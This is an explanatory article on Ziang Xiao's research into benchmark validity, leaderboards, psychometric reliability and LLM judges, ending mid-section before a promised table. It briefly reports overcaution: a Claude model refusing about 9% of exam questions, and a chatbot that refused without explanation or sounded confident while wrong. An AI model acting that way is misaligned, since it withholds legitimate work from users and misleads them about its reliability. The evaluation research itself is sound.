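# Ziang Xiao on validity and reliability in evaluating large language models

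## Benchmark scores, leaderboards and the idea of measurement

Ziang Xiao is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how to evaluate large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers and researchers compare these models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Xiao argues that a benchmark is a measuring instrument, and that its builders should provide the same evidence for it that psychologists and exam boards should provide for their tests. He studied psychology, statistics and computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, earned a doctorate in computer science there, and was a postdoctoral researcher in the fairness and ethics group at Microsoft Research Montréal. The research funder Schmidt Sciences lists a project of his on improving AI benchmarks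 with psychometrics, the science of mental testing.

### From a benchmark to a leaderboard

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their total or average benchmark scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes one called the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm runs every model through nine benchmarks under the same conditions. It groups the results into knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and each category makes up a quarter of the total.

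The nine benchmarks are quite different. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 hard questions, and a language model checks whether each answer matches the correct one. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The firm runs each task three times, and an attempt that fails any blocking check gets zero. AA-Briefcase has 91 office tasks. LLM judges (language models that score another model's output) check the work against a list of criteria and compare submissions in pairs, which yields a rating like those used in chess. To combine this rating with the percentages from the other tests, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. It then calculates a weighted sum of the results, with a weight of 15% for AA-Briefcase and 10% for HLE-Diamond.

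When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has since taken first place among 74 models with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

Most readers of such a table will infer that the higher-scoring model is more capable, and the firm encourages this inference. It grants that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but it presents the number as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence" and says it is confident that no existing metric is more useful for comparing models.

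Many things must be true for the inference to hold. At the October launch, six different models led the nine benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, then 12 points behind the overall leader, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, so the table ranks models at particular settings. Scores also depend on the choice of tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Claude Fable 5.1 a then-record 66. The models did not become worse after that, but once the firm had swapped some benchmarks and upgraded others, the top score was 58, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose maker lets others download and run it) had grown from 3 points to 12.

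A model's rank can depend on how testers treat its refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer about 9% of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the forerunner of HLE-Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, reports that the model ranked at or near the top where an older Claude model answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Developers also choose which results to publish, and Baack et al. (2026) point out that the benchmark results in press releases and company blogs are unlikely to reflect everything a company tested internally.

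### What a reading exam measures

Psychologists and educators have dealt with this kind of problem for a century, and a school exam is the easiest way to learn their terms. Suppose a school wants to know how well its pupils read. Reading comprehension is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that a test is meant to measure through something visible. So the school picks three passages, writes ten questions on each and gives the teachers an answer key. Turning the construct into tasks and scores in this way is called operationalization. Each question is an item. The metric is whatever turns a response into a score, in this case the answer key together with the teacher who applies it.

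An exam is reliable to the degree that scores stay the same when the school repeats the measurement. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies*, a set of teaching slides by Xiao, Blodgett and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of checking this. To check test-retest reliability, the school gives the same pupils the exam again and compares their scores. Internal consistency is the degree to which scores on different items correlate, as they should if the items all measure one construct.

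Suppose one of the passages comes from a novel that one class read last term. That class will do well on it this week and again next week, so its scores are stable, but they are too high as measures of reading comprehension. The psychologist Samuel Messick used nearly this case in his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* to illustrate what he called construct-irrelevant easiness. He also described the reverse, a test of subject knowledge written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail it even if they know the subject. A test can also be too narrow, as when a reading exam asks only for facts that the passage states outright.

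Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those that had the site in their training data. The benchmark therefore reliably measures how well models remember particular solutions. Adding more items from the same site would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't strengthen the case that these models can code.

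Messick held that validity is a property of what people take a score to mean, not of the test itself. Scores on the history exam written in difficult prose are misleading as a measure of historical knowledge. But the same scores may work well for predicting who will succeed in a job that requires both historical knowledge and heavy reading, because the exam's reading load is relevant to that job.

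This is now roughly the official position. As Shepard (2016) recounts, the joint *Standards* of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement define validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a particular use. The chapter on the subject, APA's *Validity*, adds that a score rarely has only one possible meaning, and makes test developers and users responsible for specifying the one they intend. By that standard, "overall language model intelligence" is a proposed interpretation that needs a validity argument, and nine weighted benchmarks provide only part of the evidence for it.

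Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of the evidence on its validity, but he treated harm to a group as a measurement problem only if it happened because the test measured badly. If the test accurately described a real difference, he considered an unwelcome result a problem for social policy.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds instead that a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The Stanford chapter adopts this definition but uses Messick's method of gathering evidence, because scores alone don't show what caused them. Borsboom's condition is harder for an intelligence index to meet than Messick's. If "intelligence" in language models is just a convenient name for a set of separate skills, there is no single thing for the index to measure, even if the average is useful.

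### Xiao's argument from 2024 to 2026

In 2023, Xiao and three co-authors used measurement theory to examine metrics, but his October 2024 talk at Illinois, *Towards Human-Centered Evaluation of Generative Models*, began with people's needs. Xiao (2024) observed that a single "general-purpose" model now powers a wide range of applications. He asked how to narrow the distance between what people need in those applications and what such a model can offer, which he calls the socio-technical gap. He drew his remedy from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology, and later turned to tools for designing benchmarks and checking metrics.

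In November 2024, Xiao and three colleagues taught a three-hour tutorial at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies* (Blodgett, Cheung et al., 2024) set out a framework called measurement modeling, which separates what researchers want to measure from how they measure it, so that they can check whether the two match. The tutorial then covered methods from human-computer interaction, including field studies, lab studies, surveys and simulations. Much of the material concerns a trade-off between realism and cost. According to the slides, automatic metrics and ratings by crowd workers are easy and inexpensive, but often sacrifice realism and validity. The slides describe such methods as often useful early in development, but insufficient for systems that already affect people's lives.

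In a May 2026 talk at Stanford, *Evaluation is Power. How can we use it well?*, Xiao based good evaluation on two foundations, now putting validity first and human-centeredness second. According to the abstract, evaluation influences which systems people think are worth building, what the field regards as progress, and what companies release and governments regulate, but current practice falls short of that responsibility. Benchmarks often fail to measure what they are claimed to measure, and practitioners rarely find that the results help them improve anything. To address the first problem, Xiao proposes building benchmarks as measurement instruments with explicit assumptions. The abstract ends with OpenEval, an infrastructure project meant to put both foundations into practice.

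Xiao warns that even a methodologically rigorous evaluation can widen the socio-technical gap if researchers chose the construct without the people it concerns. A school could build an excellent reading exam when its pupils needed practice in writing. The exam would pass every validity check, but teachers would spend the year on the wrong thing. Asking people what they need is not enough either, because the resulting test may still fail to measure it.

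### The case for leaderboards

Once a benchmark exists, a laboratory can test a new model on it without recruiting participants, and the results are comparable because every model faces the same items and scoring rule. Running the test can still be expensive, at $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how the case for a new machine learning algorithm largely depends on whether it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

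In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt accepts the standard criticisms that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. He defends benchmarks on the grounds that rankings replicate even though scores do not. Popular image models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny, pixelated pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, a noisy collection from the web that resembles ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. On Hardt's account, researchers can find out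 which of two designs is better without a theory of what "76% correct" means.

Hardt does not think this stability extends automatically to language models. Image researchers could train every design on the same data, but language models' training data is unknown, and a worse model may score higher because it was trained with the test in mind. Averaging many benchmarks creates another problem, since adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

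*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The tau between GSM8K and MathQA was only 0.55, although both test mathematics. That looks like a failure of convergent validity, the requirement that measures of the same construct agree.

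They then gave every model the same training on each benchmark's practice material before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76 (88% of pairs), and to 0.84 for the two mathematics tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, a March 2026 follow-up, gets a similar result without separate training data.

 
That paper also reports that the method leaves rankings alone where they already agree.

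This restores the ranking but has drawbacks. The models in the main experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also requires further training of each model, whereas the Intelligence Index tests models as their makers offer them. More importantly, preparing the models equally changes what the ranking measures. It shows which model has the most potential after training for a task, but most people who consult a leaderboard want to know which model will work best as it is. In Messick's terms, these are different interpretations, and each needs its own evidence.

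Some newer benchmarks do produce stable rankings of models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared rankings on its public tasks and a held-out set, and found a tau of 0.88 across 24 entries. That is good evidence that the ranking holds for new items of the same kind, but it can't establish that the items measure teamwork. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company, also scored 12 models on real changes. In 89% of model pairs, the model with the higher benchmark score was also the better forecaster on those changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, but with so few models and a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92, the true agreement could be much weaker.

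The defence therefore answers part of Xiao's first complaint. A benchmark can still help someone choose between two models, provided its ranking carries over to the tasks that person cares about, even if its label remains in doubt. When Zhang and colleagues equalized preparation, a single statistical dimension accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across all 24 benchmarks, up from 70%, and it tracked the amount of computation used to train each model. This helps with ranking, but makes it harder to claim that one benchmark measures commonsense reasoning and another medical knowledge, because discriminant validity requires that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely.

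Rankings are also of little use to those, such as hospitals and regulators, who need to know whether a system is good enough, because even the best of 74 models may not be. Developers learn little from a rank about what to fix, which was Xiao's complaint on behalf of practitioners. A ranking can also replicate perfectly even when it is based on tasks that nobody outside the laboratory needs done.

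## Testing the metric that scores the answers

A multiple-choice question needs only an answer key. But many tasks people give language models, such as summarizing an article, have no single right answer, so a benchmark for them needs a metric that can grade open-ended text. Older metrics count the words a model's summary shares with a human-written one, while newer ones use an LLM as a judge to grade the text.

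In 2023, researchers usually vetted a metric by checking how well it correlated with human ratings. In *Evaluation Metrics* (2023), Ziang Xiao, Susu Zhang, Vivian Lai and Q. Vera Liao objected that this gives little information about a metric's quality, and that the human ratings often had problems of their own. They proposed a framework called MetricEval, which checks metrics the way test designers check exams. They take the benchmark as given and test whether the metric scores it reliably and validly.

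### Separating signal from noise

MetricEval starts from classical test theory, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. The theory treats every observed score as the sum of two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the score that a metric gives a model, $T$ is the model's true score, and $E$ is random error, which averages out to zero over many repetitions. Because the error is unrelated to the true score, the variances add up: $\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2$. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in observed scores, across models, that comes from true differences between the models:

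$$\rho_{XT}^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

A coefficient of 1 means the scores have no random error, and 0 means all the differences between them are noise. A consistent error, such as a preference for long summaries, doesn't average out, so it doesn't lower the coefficient.

Nobody can observe $T$ or $E$ directly, so MetricEval estimates reliability in two ways. The first, stability, is the test-retest check from the school exam. Researchers score the same outputs twice and correlate the two sets of scores across models. The two scores for a model are $T + E_1$ and $T + E_2$. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, the two sets share only $T$, so their correlation equals $\sigma_T^2 / \sigma_X^2$, which is the reliability coefficient. A metric that counts shared words is perfectly stable because it gives the same score every time, but an LLM judge may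 score the same output differently on the second run.

The second estimate, consistency, concerns the test items. If the benchmark had used other articles, would the models have scored about the same? MetricEval uses Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sigma_{Y_j}^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

$J$ is the number of items, $Y_j$ is a model's score on item $j$, $\sigma_{Y_j}^2$ is the variance of that score across models, and $X$ is now the total over all items. If the item scores are uncorrelated across models, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more strongly the item scores correlate, the more the total varies and the closer alpha comes to 1. In theory alpha is a lower bound on the true reliability.

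The remedies differ too. Averaging several runs helps an unstable metric, while an inconsistent one needs more test items.

Reliability also gives a margin of error for a metric's scores. Combining the formulas for the variances and for reliability gives the standard error, $\sigma_E = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho_{XT}^2}$, where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\rho_{XT}^2$ is the reliability. The paper calculates this for METEOR, which matches the words of a summary to those of a reference summary, allowing for synonyms and paraphrases. After rescaling, the models' average METEOR scores had a standard deviation of 0.38, and the metric's consistency was 0.966. The standard error is therefore $0.38 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.966} \approx 0.07$, and the paper concludes that a gap of less than 0.07 between two models is of limited interest.

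That threshold is lenient, because both scores in a comparison have error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $0.07 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.10$, so a gap would have to reach about 0.2 to pass the usual 95% test.

The consistency of 0.966 also depends on how much the models' scores differ. If the standard deviation fell to 0.10 in a new group of models while the error stayed at 0.07, reliability would drop to $1 - 0.07^2/0.10^2$, or about 0.5, even though the metric had not changed. This matters most at the top of a leaderboard, where models tend to score close together, as they did in the October Intelligence Index.

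### What a score should and should not correlate with

MetricEval also includes several checks on validity. One is concurrent validity, the metric's correlation with a measure researchers already trust, usually expert ratings. It matters when a cheap metric is meant to replace an expensive one. Noise in either measure limits this correlation, which can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a metric has a reliability of 0.8 and the expert ratings 0.9, even a metric that measures exactly the right construct would correlate with the ratings at no more than about 0.85.

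The other checks compare several sets of scores. For convergent validity, two experts' ratings of the coherence of the same summaries should agree. For discriminant validity, one expert's ratings of coherence and fluency should agree less than the two experts' coherence ratings do. If they agree more, the scores probably depend more on the rater than on the summaries. A multitrait-multimethod table shows all these correlations, with every quality (a "trait") scored by every rater or metric (a "method").

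Factor analysis goes a step further and models each score as a mixture of a few unobserved dimensions:

$$X_j = \lambda_{j1}f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{jK}f_K + U_j$$

$X_j$ is now the score on measure $j$, the $f$ terms are the $K$ hidden factors, each loading $\lambda$ is how strongly a factor affects the measure, and $U_j$ is the part of the score the factors don't explain, including error. In the confirmatory version, researchers set some loadings to zero in advance and then check whether the data fit. For instance, they might specify that coherence ratings depend only on a coherence factor.

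### The 2023 case study

Xiao and colleagues tried all this on SummEval, a public dataset of 1,700 news summaries written by 17 models. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The team added 16 types of automatic metric, including G-Eval, which uses GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rate summaries.

Most of the metrics were highly stable. The LLM judges were less stable, and some fell below 0.9, the conventional threshold for good reliability, though GPT-4 was more stable than GPT-3.5. ROUGE metrics count the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, and the versions that count longer sequences were less consistent across articles.

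The experts also seemed to have trouble separating coherence from relevance. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but each expert's coherence and relevance ratings correlated almost as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71. A factor model with four separate qualities fitted the data well, but its coherence and relevance factors correlated at 0.86, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the other pairs. Because the two qualities are distinct by definition, the paper suggests that the rating process may be at fault, and recommends reviewing the definitions, the instructions to raters and the test set.

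The raters may not be at fault, however. The second expert's coherence ratings correlated more strongly with the *first* expert's relevance ratings (0.74) than with the second expert's own (0.65). A personal habit of giving similar marks for everything can't explain that. The experts may have shared a misunderstanding, or the models that wrote coherent summaries may also have included the relevant facts. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

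For the GPT-4 judge, the correlations with the experts (Kendall's tau again) were as follows:

| GPT-4's score for | Experts' coherence | Experts' consistency | Experts' fluency | Experts' relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

GPT-4's consistency and relevance scores each correlated most strongly with expert ratings of the same quality, but its coherence score correlated at 0.65 with coherence and at 0.75 with both fluency and relevance. By the usual standard of the time, 0.65 would have counted in GPT-4's favour, and the problem shows only in comparison with the other correlations. The paper therefore prefers SummaQA, an older metric based on question answering, for measuring consistency. SummaQA's correlation with the expert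 ratings was slightly lower than GPT-4's, but it responded only to consistency.

These numbers are shaky, though. Seventeen models form 136 pairs. A tau of 0.65 means that the judge and the experts put 112 of them in the same order, and 0.75 means 119, so the finding about coherence rests on a difference of seven pairs. The data also come from a single dataset of news summaries, and the paper did not examine predictive validity, such as whether a high score predicts that readers will find a summary useful. The methods also cannot identify the dimensions they detect. Factor analysis can indicate that four dimensions lie behind a set of ratings, but researchers still have to argue that one of them is coherence.

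The judges in the study are long out of date, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### How reliable LLM judges are now

Unstable verdicts have become the smaller problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and had 16 of them repeat their judgments three to five times. At temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, average test-retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. At temperature 1, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped on repetition. Sloppy writing also tends to affect newer judges less. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added informal wording to the texts, which changed about 2% of a GPT judge's verdicts and about 12% of a Llama judge's.

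Later work casts more doubt on MetricEval's other estimate, alpha. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten facts, and computed the version of alpha for yes/no scores. Haiku's verdicts gave an alpha of 0.5223. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts, which gave 0.5231. By this measure, a perfect judge would have looked almost no more reliable than Haiku, which got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations with that error rate, alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

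As in the METEOR example, alpha depends on spread, so an alpha on its own reflects the test material as much as the metric. MetricEval partly avoids this problem by comparing all its metrics on the same summaries. Even then, the metric with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate, because errors repeated within an answer can raise alpha.

There is also a source of noise that neither estimate covers, which is the choice of judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it with generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that splits the error by source. In simplified form:

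$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \dots}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance from true differences between the systems under test, $\sigma_{si}^2$ is the variance from items that favour particular systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance from judges that do the same. The numbers of items and judges are $n_i$ and $n_j$. The item term and the omitted terms shrink as $n_i$ grows, but the judge term does not, so with one judge, reliability can never exceed $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2)$, however many items the benchmark has.

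With six current judges and a general 0-to-5 scale, Anand put this ceiling at 0.80 for MT-Bench questions and between 0.83 and 0.93 for three other sets. A single judge fell just short of 0.8 on MT-Bench no matter how many questions were used, whereas five judges could reach it with thirty. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers instead of grading one, although that estimate rests on only 11 systems. A system also won these comparisons 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to run both orders.

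Systems of similar quality remain hard to rank. Among ten frontier models, true differences between systems accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in scores on the MT-Bench questions, and a single judge would misorder neighbours in the top ten 45% to 49% of the time. Those neighbours differed by about 0.01 points, so their order matters little, but leaderboards still rank them. Anand also collected 17 improvements that published papers had claimed on MT-Bench. The median was 0.17 points on a 5-point scale, and all 17 were below 0.54, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect with the benchmark's 80 questions. That threshold is probably somewhat too high, because the panel used to estimate it included a deliberately weak judge and scored answers on a coarser scale than MT-Bench's own.

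The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes in its textbook that noise from prompts and human annotators is often larger than the differences between the models a benchmark is meant to separate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report more reassuring results in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. They tested ten reasoning models as judges with various prompts and scales, and found that accuracy rarely changed and that judges were broadly trustworthy in aggregate. However, leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with a more detailed prompt and differed by up to 56.1 points between models.

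### Whether they measure the right thing

A judge's leniency does little harm to a ranking if the same judge grades every model and is equally lenient to all, but it matters a great deal when a score has to reach a fixed threshold. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays. On a Portuguese set with a scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' average marks differed by up to 219 points, even though all the judges correlated about equally with human graders (0.47 to 0.56). Upgrading a judge to a newer version moved marks by up to 133 points. Repeating the grading made the marks steadier but no more accurate. Calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove, so this remedy takes little effort for anyone who has such essays.

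High stability can even result from bias. A judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly consistent as long as the order stayed the same. Norman and colleagues found a mild version of this in Qwen 3 8B, which had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such preference, so judges are still worth using, but each should be checked for position bias.

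Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test validity more directly. They make small edits to a text, some of which change the quality being judged and some of which don't. A valid judge should respond to the first kind and ignore the second. Judges that did well at ignoring irrelevant edits, averaging 0.945, scored only 0.319 at responding to relevant ones. MetricEval has no equivalent experiment. This one is probably the most useful addition since 2023, because it deliberately changes the quality being judged instead of inferring it from correlations.

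The 2023 finding about blurred qualities has held up, at least for somewhat older LLM judges. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four such judges, including GPT-4o-mini, to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so five scores carried little more information than one. Human graders also blur criteria together, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that LLM judges do this more than trained people, and halved the effect by asking for each score in a separate request. When Feuer and colleagues separated the criteria, the scores changed a good deal but the ranking of models did not. Separate requests therefore seem worthwhile for finding out what a model is bad at, but less so for a leaderboard.

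How closely LLM judges agree with people depends on the task. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if the three verdicts were equally common. The 85% figure excludes cases that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the same judge's kappa was 0.84.

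Adding judges and articles doesn't bring the scores fully into agreement with the experts either. Anand reused SummEval, the dataset from the 2023 case study, and expanded the design from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The LLM judges were also more consistent with one another than the experts were, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from noise in the experts' ratings.

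It is still unclear whether human ratings should be the standard. Chen and colleagues reproduced 67% of MT-Bench's human votes with a program that used only surface features of the text. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow several reasonable interpretations, while the usual validation procedure reduces the human ratings to one "gold" label per item. A judge that interprets the instructions differently from the majority then counts as wrong, even if its interpretation is just as defensible. Better statistics won't fix this, because the instructions never specified which quality raters should look for.

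## Deciding what to measure and designing the benchmark

Before anyone can tell raters which quality to look for, someone has to decide which qualities matter. Xiao thinks the people who will use a model should determine this. Some other researchers who also draw on measurement theory prefer to measure general abilities.

### Starting from what people need

In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) take the idea of a socio-technical gap from Mark Ackerman, a researcher in human-computer interaction. Ackerman argued in 2000 that the gap never closes completely, because human activity is flexible and depends on the situation, while software needs formal rules. Liao and Xiao want evaluators to find out how large the gap is for each common use of a model, and to help narrow it.

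In "Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap", Liao and Xiao place evaluation methods on two scales. Context realism is how closely a test resembles the situation in which people will use the model. Human requirement realism is how well the scores reflect what people in that situation need.

Their example is a model that summarizes a person's earlier emails and chats to help with later ones. The summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand and be actionable, meaning it helps the person write the next message. A standard summarization benchmark might use news articles and compare the model's summary with a journalist's. Such a test does poorly on both scales, because news articles aren't personal messages and similarity to one reference is little evidence that the reader could act on the summary.

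Human raters can judge more qualities, but they can hardly judge whether a summary is actionable without knowing what it is for. Liao and Xiao suggest describing the situation to them. A field study, in which people use the summarizer for their own messages, is even more realistic but usually costs the most.

Liao and Xiao accept methods that take fewer resources if researchers use more realistic methods to design and check them. Researchers would first run a field study to learn what people need, then use its data to help validate a protocol for human raters, and develop an automatic metric last.

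Liao and Xiao assumed the three needs in their example and did not survey anyone. In *From Queries to Criteria* (2025), Hyk, McCormick and colleagues, including Xiao, studied users. They ran a chatbot on the Space Telescope Science Institute's internal messaging system for four weeks, where it answered questions using the astronomy literature. They analyzed the 368 questions that astronomers sent and interviewed 11 of the users.

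All the interviewees cared about correctness, but eight of them also judged how the bot qualified its answers. These eight disliked it when the bot sounded confident while wrong, or refused to answer without explaining why. A multiple-choice science test can't measure this, because the model only picks an option.

The team then built a small benchmark from 40 of the real questions, with answers written by astronomers. GPT-4o mini rated how close the bot's original answers were to the astronomers' answers, and these ratings correlated at 0.82 with the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This is encouraging for Liao and Xiao's plan, since an automated score tracked users' opinions. But the result comes from one bot, at most 40 answers, and volunteers from a single institute. It shows that the score can pick out the answers these users liked, but it doesn't show that the benchmark would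 rank different models as users would.

### Measuring general abilities instead

Language models have far too many uses for evaluators to study each one this way, and people give general-purpose models tasks that no tester anticipated. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes measuring the constructs that underlie performance on many tasks and using them to predict performance on new ones. Wang and colleagues argue that if a model excels at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, evaluators can confidently predict how it will do as a medical assistant without testing it on specific medical tasks.

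In their method, researchers first identify constructs by consulting experts or applying factor analysis to existing scores. They then write items that depend on the intended construct and as little as possible on anything else. Finally, they check reliability and validity, including whether the scores predict outcomes such as user satisfaction. Wang and colleagues warn against simply giving models tests made for humans. For example, reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a model's answers.

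In a revised version of their paper, Liao and Xiao reply to this view without naming Wang. They call it problematic, and even irresponsible, to organize the field around theoretical constructs such as intelligence without considering how models work in real settings and affect people. Test developers validate human ability tests by checking how well scores predict later success in life and work, and critics say even these tests fail people with unusual trajectories. Liao and Xiao want evidence from real uses before anyone relies on similar constructs for models.

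Both positions make success in real use the final check. They disagree mostly about what predicts that success, so a study could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would pick several real uses, give people a range of models, and measure how well each model met their needs. They would then try to predict those results from general ability scores and from a benchmark made for each use. If the ability scores predicted the results about as well as the benchmarks did, even for uses that played no part in developing the ability tests, it would be hard to justify a separate study of every use. The ability scores should also predict better than a plain average of benchmark results, since otherwise the separate constructs add nothing.

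Some of the evidence so far favours Wang. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, uses 18 rubrics to describe what tasks demand and what models can do. The team, which includes three of Wang's co-authors, reports that the resulting profiles robustly predict performance on new task instances. Such prediction is an important part of Wang's claim, although a model can perform a task well without giving users what they need.

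Some evidence from medicine supports the other side. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of medical guidelines but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios, and their ranking changed. A hospital that relied on the guideline scores would have badly overestimated all ten. The changes in rank are weaker evidence, because the guideline scores were so close together that their order may mean little.

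Wang could reply that guideline recall was the wrong construct. The realistic scenarios also helped locate the weakness, as the models averaged 0.770 for identifying clinical information but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations. So realistic tasks can help researchers decide which abilities to measure.

A harder problem for Wang is that the constructs may not be separable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. A single general ability might still predict a lot, but it wouldn't support a profile with separate scores for communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving. For now, general ability scores seem useful for shortlisting models,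 but a hospital that already knows what it wants a model for should test models for that use.

### Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design

After choosing a construct, benchmark builders have to turn it into items and scores. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), which Xiao co-authored, proposes a procedure for this called Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design. The procedure is adapted from evidence-centered design, a framework that Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed for educational tests. In it, a benchmark is a way to collect evidence about a model's capabilities, which is the paper's term for constructs.

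The builders first state the benchmark's intended use, including what it will test, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret them. A benchmark that helps a hospital choose a summarizer for medical records needs different items from one that compares the linguistic abilities of models and humans.

The rest of the design has five modules. In each, the builders must describe their choice, justify it by explaining how it should help produce the right evidence, and support that explanation with theory or data. In the reading exam, for instance, the school would describe its three passages. It might justify them by saying that they give no class an advantage, and support this by checking what each class has already read. A worksheet turns the procedure into 20 questions.

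Liu and colleagues tried the worksheet on HELM, a large benchmark that Percy Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022. HELM reuses existing datasets and reports several qualities besides accuracy, including social bias. Liao and Xiao had praised HELM for specifying the task and type of text behind each score, though they wanted people's needs to determine which uses and metrics it included. The table shows the five modules applied to HELM's measurement of social bias.

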